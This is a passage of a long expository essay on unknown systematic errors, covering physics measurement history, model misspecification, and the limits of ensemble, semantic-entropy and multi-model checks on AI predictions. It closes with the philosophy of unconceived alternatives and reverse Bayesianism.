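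Bailey considered several ordinary explanations for the heavy tail. If all researchers understated their uncertainties by the same factor, the result would be a wider bell curve without the heavy tail. Publication bias is also an implausible explanation, because researchers would have to discard millions of results from bell-curve data for each false five-sigma result (one with z above 5). Leaving out measurements from before 2000 made little difference in most fields. Some outliers were plain mistakes. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram when the true value was about 31.

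Careful laboratories had the problem too. When Bailey looked only at six leading national laboratories, their measurements of physical standards such as mass and length had much lighter tails, though still heavier than a bell curve's. In chemical analysis, such as measuring mercury in salmon, their results had tails about as heavy as everyone else's.

These percentages differ from the share of measurements that are wrong, because one bad measurement can disagree with many others. If one of ten laboratories is badly off, it disagrees with the other nine, so 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%, disagree. Two medical trials may also disagree without either being wrong, because they studied different patients or defined a side effect differently. But comparing pairs cannot detect an error that both measurements share, so the true errors may be larger than the disagreements suggest. Physics results published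 close together in time agreed better than those published far apart, which suggests that shared methods or expectations influenced them.

Older studies avoided part of this problem by comparing early measurements with much better later ones. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012; first published in 1986) did this for physical constants and particle properties. Only 2% of true values should lie outside a 98% interval, but 7% did for 306 estimates of particle properties, and between 7% and 57% did in seven smaller sets of estimates. Physicists were thus overconfident to a degree that psychologists also find in ordinary judgment. In experiments summarised by CCSP (2008), a draft report of the US Climate Change Science Program, between 5% and 50% of answers fell outside people's 98% intervals.

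Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, compared old and new measurements of the same quantities, using only pairs in which the new measurement was at least four times as precise, so that it could stand in for the true value. In one pair, the 1961 recommended value for the electron's mass was 3.3 standard errors from the 1990 value. In three data sets from nuclear and particle physics, 15% to 30% of the old values were more than two standard errors from the new ones, whereas a normal distribution predicts 5%. About 5% were more than four standard errors away, roughly 700 times the predicted share. These figures exclude deviations of more than ten standard errors, which Shlyakhter treated as probable blunders.

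### Trains, a cable and dust

In the 1990s, physicists at CERN were measuring the mass of a particle called the Z boson with the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which ran through a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel. They needed to know the energy of the beams to about 20 parts per million. Four experiments used the same beams, so an error in the energy would have shifted all four results together, and averaging them would not have removed the error. The physicists had already found that the moon's position and local rainfall affected the beam energy.

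*The Influence of Train Leakage Currents on the LEP Dipole Field* (Bravin, Brun and colleagues, 1997) describes how physicists had monitored the magnetic field in a reference magnet on the surface. In 1995 they also put probes into two magnets in the tunnel. The field there jumped and drifted upwards during the day, but the reference magnet showed only about a tenth of this drift. The jumps stopped every night between midnight and half past four. A man from the Geneva utility company correctly suggested that trains were the cause.

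On November 13, 1995, the team simultaneously recorded the voltage on the railway tracks, the current along LEP's metal beam pipe and the magnetic field. All three peaked when the 16:50 express left Geneva for Paris. Some of the current that should have returned through the rails was leaking into the ground and flowing along the beam pipe. After a large spike in this current, the magnets did not quite return to their earlier strength. Over ten hours, this raised the beam energy by a few million electronvolts, but the physicists wanted to know the energy to within about one million. Operators usually calibrated the beam energy after the experiments had finished taking data, when the field had already risen, so every repeat of the calibration would have overestimated the energy during the preceding hours.

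The LEP team found its error in time to correct for it. In 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from CERN had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. *Why outliers are good for science* (Bailey, 2018) describes the result as a six-sigma effect, so random noise was a very unlikely explanation. The physicists repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got nearly the same result, because the timing signal still passed through the same badly connected cable. The repetition ruled out an error in their analysis of the long pulses, but not one in the equipment both runs used.

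In 2014 the team running BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had detected gravitational waves from the beginning of the universe, seen as a faint pattern in the oldest light in the sky. This too was a six-sigma result. The pattern was real, but dust in our galaxy can produce a similar one, and the team had underestimated the dust. BICEP2 observed at a single frequency, so a longer run would only have measured the same combined signal more precisely. Distinguishing dust from gravitational waves required data at other frequencies, where dust shines more strongly.

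### What consistency checks can catch

Physicists look for unknown errors by changing the conditions of an experiment and seeing whether the result changes. When Henry Cavendish measured the strength of gravity in 1798, the attraction between the test masses drifted slowly during each run. According to Bailey, he suspected magnetism and replaced some of the masses with magnets, but this made no difference. He then heated the masses with oil lamps and cooled them with ice, and the drift changed. Small temperature differences that had seemed harmless were creating air currents, which caused the drift.

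A consistency check compares results obtained under two sets of conditions. If the bias is b₁ under the old conditions and b₂ under the new ones, the two averages differ by b₁ − b₂ plus noise. The true value cancels, so nobody needs to know it, but the bias also cancels if b₁ and b₂ are equal. The check therefore detects only a change in the bias. Cavendish could find the air currents because lamps and ice changed them.

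The change also has to be large enough to stand out from the noise. Suppose the distance sensor has its 2-centimetre bias only when it is warm. With 50 warm and 50 cold readings, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2 centimetres, and the engineers would notice the shift only about one time in six. With 5,000 of each, the standard error is 0.2 centimetres, and they would almost certainly notice it. So more data helps to find a systematic error, provided that the conditions vary in a way that affects it and somebody compares the results. Bailey sees this as one advantage of the five-sigma rule that particle physicists use for discoveries. A signal that strong can be divided and its parts compared, as physicists did with the Higgs boson across two experiments and several collision energies.

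Machine-learning developers often test a model by splitting the data at random, but this leaves any bias that affects the whole collection equally present in both parts. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend splitting the data by something physically meaningful instead, such as energy or experiment. They also recommend blind analysis, in which researchers hide the final result from themselves until they have settled the method, so that they don't stop looking for errors once the answer looks right.

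Researchers who repeat a measurement always leave some part of it unchanged, and that part may be the faulty one. In 1913, the physicist Robert Millikan published a value for the charge of the electron, based on the motion of oil drops in air, that was 15 times as precise as earlier ones. Over the next decade, further measurements by Millikan and his current or former students agreed with it, but they all used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The discrepancy emerged only after 1928, when other physicists began measuring the charge with X-rays, and physicists did not trace it to the viscosity figure until 1936. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light similarly converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below today's.

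As with the X-ray method, engineers could check the car's distance sensor against a surveyor's tape or a second sensor that works on a different principle and has its own calibration. If the two measurements disagree, the engineers know that something is wrong, but not which instrument is at fault. If they agree, both could still be wrong because they rely on the same false assumption, such as a faulty drawing of where the sensors sit on the car.

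### A pattern in the surprises

Textbooks on error analysis usually leave out unknown errors because nobody can calculate them, but Bailey argues that they are not completely unpredictable. The heavy tails have a similar shape in fields as different as medicine and nuclear physics, so past disagreements give some idea of how often a new measurement will be badly wrong, even though nobody can say which one or why. Similarly, Knight's champagne maker knew roughly how many bottles would burst, but not which ones.

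Bailey's explanation is that researchers are more likely to notice a large unknown error than a small one, so most of the errors that remain are small. If researchers made many independent checks, large errors would almost disappear. The observed tails are about what one would expect if they effectively make only a few, which fits the difficulty of changing people, methods and equipment all at once. The explanation also requires that errors of all sizes occur before any checks, with large ones less common than small ones but not extremely rare. Bailey supports this by comparison with other complex systems, where software errors, power cuts and nuclear accidents show similar patterns. The model is plausible and fits the data, but other mechanisms could produce similar curves.

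Greater precision does not necessarily make the tails lighter. A more precise instrument reveals some old errors, but errors that were previously too small to notice begin to matter. Protecting against one known problem can also introduce another. In Bailey's example, a box insulates an apparatus from temperature changes but vibrates with the hum of the air conditioning.

Shlyakhter proposed a rough correction for this pattern, which is to multiply stated uncertainties by a safety factor based on past errors in the same field. For physical measurements, an interval that contains the truth 95% of the time would extend about 3.8 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. Forecasts of national populations and of US energy use had been so overconfident that the same method gives about eight standard errors. In Bailey's data, covering 95% of the differences takes 3.5 standard uncertainties in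 medicine and 9 in the interlaboratory comparisons.

The right factor therefore depends heavily on which record a researcher chooses, and Shlyakhter admitted that the available records are usually only partly relevant. For the pedestrian detector, the developers would need earlier miss rates, each with its stated margin of error and the result of a later, better test. Until they have those, they can borrow a factor from physics or medicine, but they would be guessing that their own unknown errors are similar in size.

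## Why do AI models fail to notice that they are wrong?

The spread of a sensor's readings doesn't show whether the sensor is biased. Similarly, most methods for calculating the uncertainty of an AI model's prediction can miss errors caused by the form of the model, because they compare the prediction with those of other models of the same kind. If the whole kind is unsuitable, the models can agree closely on a wrong answer, and the calculated uncertainty is low.

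### The least bad of the wrong models

Let P* be the process that really produces the data, and let P_θ be the process a model describes when its adjustable parameters have the values θ. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues define the model as misspecified if

P* ∉ {P_θ : θ ∈ Θ}

where Θ contains all the values the parameters can take. In other words, no setting of the parameters makes the model match the real process.

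Bayesian statistics is a method for learning which of several candidate models to believe. Each candidate starts with a probability. When data arrive, the statistician multiplies that probability by the probability the candidate gave to the data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling assumes that one of the candidates is true, so the probabilities add up to 1 even if all the candidates predicted the data badly.

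Suppose the developers of the pedestrian detector consider only two possible miss rates at night, 1% and 10%, and think both equally likely. The true rate is 3%. After 100 images with 3 misses, the odds in favour of 1% are

(0.01/0.10)³ × (0.99/0.90)⁹⁷ ≈ 10 to 1

After 1,000 images with 30 misses, the odds are about 14 billion to 1 in favor of a 1% miss rate over a 10% one. The developers are now practically certain that the rate is 1%, a third of the true rate. They could have noticed the error from the raw count, because a 1% rate would produce only about 10 misses. But the updating rule only compares the candidate rates with each other, and 10% fits the data even worse.

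Statisticians measure how badly a candidate fits with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p*(x)/p_θ(x)) over data from the real process, where p* is the true probability of an observation and p_θ is the candidate's. The divergence is about 0.013 for the 1% candidate and 0.037 for the 10% candidate, and the gap between them determines how fast the odds grow with each image. Berk first studied what happens to a misspecified model as data accumulate in 1966, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved for a much wider class of models that the probability concentrates on the candidates with the smallest divergence. Their result requires some technical conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi,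 Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples that show why.

Many statisticians use Bayesian methods while knowing that their model is wrong. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) explains how they can still interpret the result. The updated probabilities are the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the starting beliefs, with fit measured by the logarithm of the probability given to the data. Anyone who accepts that criterion can use these probabilities. But a probability of 99% then means only that a candidate is very likely the least bad one available, not that it has a 99% chance of being true.

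### A straight line through a curve

The same thing happens when people fit a curve. Suppose the true relation is y = x², with no noise at all, and an analyst who considers only straight lines has data with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line with the smallest average squared error has a slope equal to the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x:

slope = (1/4 − 1/6) / (1/12) = 1

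The line also has to pass through the average point, where x is 1/2 and y is 1/3, so its equation is y = x − 1/6. Between 0 and 1 it is never off by more than 0.17. At x = 2 it predicts about 1.83, but the true value is 4.

Now suppose ten analysts each collect their own data between 0 and 1 and fit their own line. They might use the spread of their ten predictions to measure how uncertain they should be.

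| Data points per analyst | Typical spread of predictions at x = 2 | Error at x = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 2.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 2.17 |

If the analysts also estimate the noise from the distances between the points and the line, they get a standard deviation of about 0.075. The data contain no noise, so all of this comes from fitting a line to a curve. Even when they include this estimate in the prediction's uncertainty, the true value at x = 2 is almost 30 standard deviations from the prediction.

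Unlike a straight line, a large enough neural network can approximate almost any curve. It would fit y = x² closely between 0 and 1. But data from that range don't determine the value at x = 2, so the network's prediction there depends on its design and training. Networks can also be biased within the range of their data, and developers' usual uncertainty estimates account poorly for that bias.

### What an ensemble measures

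A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data, each starting from different random settings and receiving the data in a different order. For every input, each network outputs a predicted value and a predicted noise variance. By the law of total variance, the ensemble's total variance is the average of the predicted noise variances, which is the aleatory part, plus the variance of the predicted values across networks, which is the epistemic part.

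A Bayesian neural network replaces the handful of networks with a probability distribution over all possible settings of one network. Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it. In one approximation, Monte Carlo dropout, they randomly switch off some of the network's units for each prediction and treat the varying predictions as an ensemble.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that such estimates leave out important parts of epistemic uncertainty. They start from a standard decomposition, which for squared error is

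expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the randomness of the outcome itself. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction over many retrainings, and variance is how much the predictions differ from one retraining to the next. Bias and variance reflect a lack of knowledge, so both should count as epistemic uncertainty. But disagreement within an ensemble measures only variance, and calculating bias would require knowing the truth.

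The bias ends up in the noise estimate. A network learns its noise variance from the distances between its predictions and the data, and these distances include the bias, so on average

estimated noise variance = true noise variance + bias²

The analysts with the straight lines made the same mistake when they found noise in noiseless data.

In a flexible network, much of the bias comes from regularisation, a set of techniques that stop the network from fitting noise in its data. For example, developers may end training early or penalise large weights. Regularisation usually improves predictions because it reduces variance more than it increases bias. It also makes the networks in an ensemble more alike, so the reported epistemic uncertainty falls while the bias rises.

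Jiménez and colleagues tested this on artificial data, for which they knew the truth. Their curve, sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)), oscillates more than seven times between x = 0 and x = 0.4 and is smooth beyond that. They added noise with a variance of x⁴, so the difficult left side had almost none and the easy right side had a lot. They then trained an ensemble of ten networks. For comparison, they drew 20 separate data sets from the same source and trained ten networks on each, for a total of 200.

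On the left side, the ensemble did not fit the oscillations. Its noise estimate there was high although the true noise was close to zero, and its epistemic estimate was low although the predictions were wrong. The ensemble also underestimated the epistemic variance, which averaged 0.007 with 100 training points, compared with 0.041 for the reference set. All ten networks were trained on the same data, so their disagreement did not measure how much the predictions would have changed with a different sample. Even the reference set's variance did not reveal the bias, because it shrank with more data in places where the average prediction was still wrong. A second test, on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, gave similar results, though the researchers could only estimate the true noise there.

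Jiménez and colleagues advise developers of safety-critical systems to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, to check for bias separately with held-out data or expert knowledge, and to use several methods. Treating estimates as lower bounds is a sensible default for ensembles, but it does not work for every method. In the same test with 100 points, two approximations to Bayesian networks gave epistemic variances of 2.1 and 4.2, far above the reference value. The researchers attribute the high values to the methods' failure to learn the curve.

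### Larger networks disagree less

Disagreement within an ensemble also tends to shrink as its members get larger. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2025) demonstrated the basic effect with 24 image classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifiers disagreed considerably about pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of their categories. Kirsch then divided the same classifiers into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and compared the averages. Larger groups disagreed less, because averaging had hidden the differences inside them.

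Kirsch suspects that a large network does something similar internally, because each layer adds up the contributions of many units. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of networks of different widths to read handwritten digits and measured disagreement as the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual networks. Making the networks 128 times as wide reduced disagreement from 0.040 to 0.010 on digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on pictures of clothing. Accuracy on digits stayed between 98% and 99%.

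The wider networks were still slightly better at separating clothing from digits, even though their uncertainty was lower. AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen picture of clothing gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen digit, rose from 82.4% to 84.8% (50% is no better than chance). The lower uncertainty is a problem mainly for systems that raise an alarm at a fixed level of disagreement, because a level tuned on small networks would be too high for large ones. Kirsch recovered some of the lost disagreement by splitting large networks into smaller parts, which supports the idea of internal averaging but does not prove it.

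### Other ways to raise an alarm

Some methods do not rely on disagreement. Out-of-distribution detection, for example, measures how far a new input lies from the training data. It would work well for the straight line at x = 2, far outside the training range of 0 to 1. The method assumes that the inputs a model gets wrong differ from the training data in the features being compared. At x = 0.01, the line is off by about 0.16, but the method would not flag the input because it lies within the training range.

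In error prediction, by contrast, developers collect cases with known answers, record where the model went wrong, and train a second model to predict these mistakes. The second model can catch bias within the range of the data. For the straight line, it would learn that the errors are largest near 0 and 1. But this method needs correct answers and relies on future mistakes following the same pattern as past ones. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested an error predictor on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The predictor performed worse when the new questions came from a different collection than its training examples.

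A model's stated confidence can be right on average but far too high or too low for particular groups of cases. For example, a model that is correct in 80% of the cases where it states 80% confidence could be correct in 95% of one half of those cases and 65% of the other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) presents a way to estimate this variation and identify the groups affected. It reports substantial variation in language models, though less in larger ones.

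A credal set is a set of probability distributions, an idea that machine learning takes from imprecise probability. The range of its predictions is informative only if the set includes the truth or something close to it. The set of all straight lines that fit the data well would still give a narrow range around 1.83 at x = 2.

Conformal prediction has a guarantee that holds even if the model is wrong. Suppose the analyst sets aside 999 data points, calculates the size of the line's error on each, and finds that the 950th smallest is about 0.14. The analyst then reports every new prediction as the line's value plus or minus 0.14. On average over repetitions of the whole procedure, at least 95% of such intervals will contain the true value if the new point is exchangeable with the 999, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 points is equally likely.

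A point at x = 2 breaks this condition, and the interval there, 1.83 ± 0.14, is as wrong as the line itself. A first winter or a new city could break it for a driverless car. The guarantee also covers only the average over all cases. In this example, nearly all the failures occur at x below about 0.025 or above about 0.975, where the interval almost always misses the true value.

### Asking a language model several times

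A language model can answer the same question differently each time, because it picks each word partly at random. Farquhar and colleagues use this variation to detect errors. In their method, semantic entropy, a program first asks the model the same question several times, usually ten. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. A second language model judges whether they do. Finally, the program estimates the probability P(c) of each group c and calculates

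semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named G12D. The semantic entropy is about 0.67 if six out of ten answers name G12C and four name G12D, and zero if all ten agree.

In tests on six models from 2023, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for distinguishing wrong answers from correct ones. A simpler measure that compared exact wordings instead of meanings scored 0.69. Semantic entropy therefore catches many arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. They state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it was trained on a common misconception. If all ten answers wrongly name G12D, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when all ten are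 correct.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined these consistent errors separately, counting an error as consistent if 15 further answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. The gap is partly built into the definition, which selects errors with hardly any variation. A more informative result is that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated questioning may therefore miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

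Training a model to follow instructions may make this worse. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on models before such training and 0.51 afterwards, which is barely better than guessing. When the researchers repeated questions the trained models had confidently answered wrongly, the models gave the same invented name for 68% of them. However, the models Farquhar and colleagues tested had also been trained to follow instructions, so the effect must depend on the models or the questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the method scored 0.58 on questions chosen because many people get them wrong, which is close to the weakness its inventors predicted.

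*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model that keeps giving the same answer is likely to be right. Each model answered difficult science questions, with four possible answers, 50 times each. GPT-4.1, released by OpenAI in 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often and was about as accurate overall. Newer models answer most of these questions correctly, so the 48% figure is probably out of date. But the comparison shows that one model can be more consistent than another without being more accurate.

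### Asking several language models

An obvious remedy is to ask a different model, preferably from another company. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how much this helps. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true, and they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

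*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%. The second model still catches most of the first one's mistakes, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

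Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

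The overlap can be even larger in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was correct on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select the correct answer.

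Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven companies had an average correlation of 0.39 when judging how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. This makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people chose, and some of the sentences were ambiguous.

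Other results are more encouraging. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026), different models writing the same program usually made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% is higher partly because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% covers all of Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few wrong answers, which makes it more likely that two models will choose the same one.

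The second way of counting is more relevant to checking one model with another, and it suggests that consulting a second model is well worthwhile. Adding many more models helps less, because some questions are too hard for all of them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. No vote among the 67 can give the right answer to those problems. However, a mistake in the answer key would also make all the models appear to fail, and with only 17 problems, a few such mistakes would matter.

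Choosing models from different companies seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. Differences in accuracy between the models mattered more than their origin.

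The same researchers found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave two models opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made an error in common. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are just as consistent as correct ones. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check could confirm only 11%. (Half of all the claims were false by design, which is probably a higher share than in ordinary use.)

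### Different causes, same data

All these checks compare outputs with other outputs or with recorded answers. Such comparisons can reveal that a model is wrong, as in 1998, when two teams of astronomers set out to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down and found that it was speeding up. But a good match with the data does not show that a model has the causes right. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues count hidden variables and causes as part of the real process P*, along with the data it produces, so a model can pass every available test of fit and still be misspecified.

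McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, uses the old theory that bad air causes disease to show how a wrong theory can fit the data. Foul smells really did predict outbreaks in the 19th century, and cleaning up filth often improved people's health. Both facts also fit the theory that germs cause disease, because germs and smells tended to occur in the same places. More records of the same kind could not have decided between the theories, which took new evidence that separated exposure to germs from the smells. McCormick also proves that, without further assumptions or new kinds of evidence, many different mechanisms can produce exactly the same data, no matter how much data there is or how precisely it is measured.

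Suppose the pedestrian detector's training and test images show pedestrians only on crosswalks. A network that has learned to recognise people could then get the same score as one that has learned to recognise upright shapes next to painted stripes. Another 10,000 images from the same crosswalks would not distinguish them, and ten networks trained on those images might all rely on the stripes. Images of people crossing elsewhere would reveal the difference, but the developers would need a reason to collect them.

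## Can probability cover possibilities nobody has thought of?

Developers will collect images of people crossing away from crosswalks only if someone suspects that the network relies on the stripes. Probability calculations depend on imagination in much the same way, because they have to start from a list of possibilities that someone has thought of.

Suppose a pedestrian detector starts missing people in the evening, and its engineers think of two explanations. They give dirt on the lens a probability of two thirds and glare from the low sun one third. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so new evidence can only move probability from one explanation to the other. But the real cause is a row of new LED street lamps. They flicker too fast for people to notice, and in some frames the camera catches them in the dark part of their cycle. This explanation isn't on the engineers' list, so it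 has no probability for new evidence to raise.

Probabilities add up to one only if they cover every possibility, and the statistician George Barnard thought that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. He made this point to Savage in a 1962 discussion, reprinted in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015).

### A probability for "something else"

An obvious repair is to add "something else" to the list and reserve some probability for it. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) describes Abner Shimony as an early advocate of the idea, in 1970. The engineers might give dirt 60%, glare 30% and something else 10%. When somebody thinks of the lamps, the engineers can take that explanation's probability out of the 10%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes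 the same move in medicine, where a newly discovered disease receives some of the probability previously given to "some other cause".

The trouble starts when evidence comes in. To apply Bayes' theorem, the engineers need to know how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. Suppose they notice that all the misses happened on one street. Dirt would cause misses everywhere, so they give this pattern a probability of 2% if dirt is to blame. The sun shines straight down some streets and not others, so they give it 10% if glare is to blame. But they cannot say how probable the pattern would be if the cause were something they have not thought of. Flickering lamps on that street would make it almost certain, while a bug in the software might make it as unlikely as dirt does. Writing q for the missing number, the updated probability of the catch-all is

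0.1q / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1q)

This is about 2% if q is 1%, and 54% if q is 50%. It ranges from 0 to 70% across all values of q, and the probabilities of dirt and glare change too.

The comparison between dirt and glare does not depend on q. Dirt was at first twice as likely as glare, and the odds of dirt to glare are now 0.012 to 0.03, or 2 to 5. The engineers have learned that glare is the more likely of their two explanations, but they still don't know whether it is probable overall.

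Steele and Stefánsson have a more basic doubt about whether "everything else" can be defined, since that would require subtracting the familiar possibilities from a complete set, which nobody has. They concede that people hold beliefs about many things they can't describe precisely, and they mention Chloé de Canson's opposing argument that rational people must have a catch-all. The engineers do seem to mean something when they talk about a cause they haven't thought of, but it's much less clear what they could predict from it.

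### Theories that nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford has offered a historical reason for giving the catch-all a large probability, at least in fundamental science. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the candidates. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already asked whether anyone would dare to claim that no other hypothesis is imaginable (quoted in Konstantinou 2022, a handout on *The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*). Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence of their time about equally well and that later scientists accepted. If so, today's scientists are probably missing some too.

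One example is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, which Ord and colleagues use for a different purpose. Kelvin calculated that the planet would have needed between 20 and 40 million years to cool, but its true age is about 4.5 billion years. He could allow for errors in the measured temperatures, but not for heat from radioactive decay, because nobody knew that radioactivity existed.

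Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, report Juha Saatsi's objection that Stanford's argument is less original than it seems. Saatsi thinks it combines two older arguments, that the same data can fit several theories and that many successful past theories turned out to be false. This objection doesn't affect the historical record. Stanford accepts that elimination usually works in everyday matters, where people can think of most of the relevant alternatives. A mechanic looking for the cause of a flat battery can therefore rely on elimination more safely than Kelvin could, and the engineers with the faulty detector are probably somewhere in between.

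Even a perfect historical record would help estimate only one of the two numbers the catch-all needs. With that record, the engineers might reserve 30% for something else instead of 10%, but q would be as uncertain as before.

### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists encounter the same problem in contracts, because two parties cannot agree in advance who will pay for something neither has foreseen. Oliver Hart gave the example of planning his own house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) cite this case in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* and prove that the usual model of knowledge cannot represent a person in Hart's position.

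The model starts from a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event, such as "the city forbids the driveway", is the set of states in which it happens. Dekel and colleagues make three assumptions about someone who is unaware of an event. First, the person does not know that it is true, and does not know that they do not know. Second, they can never know that they are unaware of that particular event. Third, they are unaware that they are unaware of it. Hart may well have suspected he had overlooked something, but he could not have known it was the driveway rule.

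The contradiction starts with the statement "Hart does not know that he is unaware of the driveway rule". The second assumption makes this statement true in every state. The third implies that Hart is unaware of his own unawareness of the rule. The first assumption applies to that unawareness too, so he does not know that he does not know about it, which means he does not know the statement. But the usual model assumes that people know anything that is true in every state, so all these assumptions can hold together only if nobody is ever unaware of anything.

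Dekel and colleagues also tried a weaker assumption, that people who are aware of a statement recognise obvious truths about it, such as "if it rains, it rains". This was hardly better, because it implies that anyone unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

They trace the problem to using the same states to describe both how the world might be and how the person thinks it might be. If Hart has never thought of the driveway rule, it should be neither true nor false in the states he considers. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, built a more general model that allows for unawareness. Some philosophers dispute how much the original theorem shows, arguing that the usual model can represent some of the several notions of awareness.

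Either way, whoever builds such a model has to know about the driveway rule to describe Hart as unaware of it. So engineers cannot use these models to find out what they themselves have overlooked, though economists can use them to study why contracts fail.

### Keeping the old ratios

Sooner or later somebody may think of the lamps. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not cover this moment, because the engineers have not learned that something on their list is true. Their list has grown. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two possibilities from the old list, P is the old probability and P₊ the new one, then

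P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the engineers had no catch-all and gave dirt two thirds and glare one third. They then decide that the lamps deserve 25%. Dividing the remaining 75% in the old ratio of two to one gives dirt 50% and glare 25%. The rule does not produce the 25% for the lamps. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, point out that the rule leaves the new probabilities partly open, and they add an assumption to narrow them.

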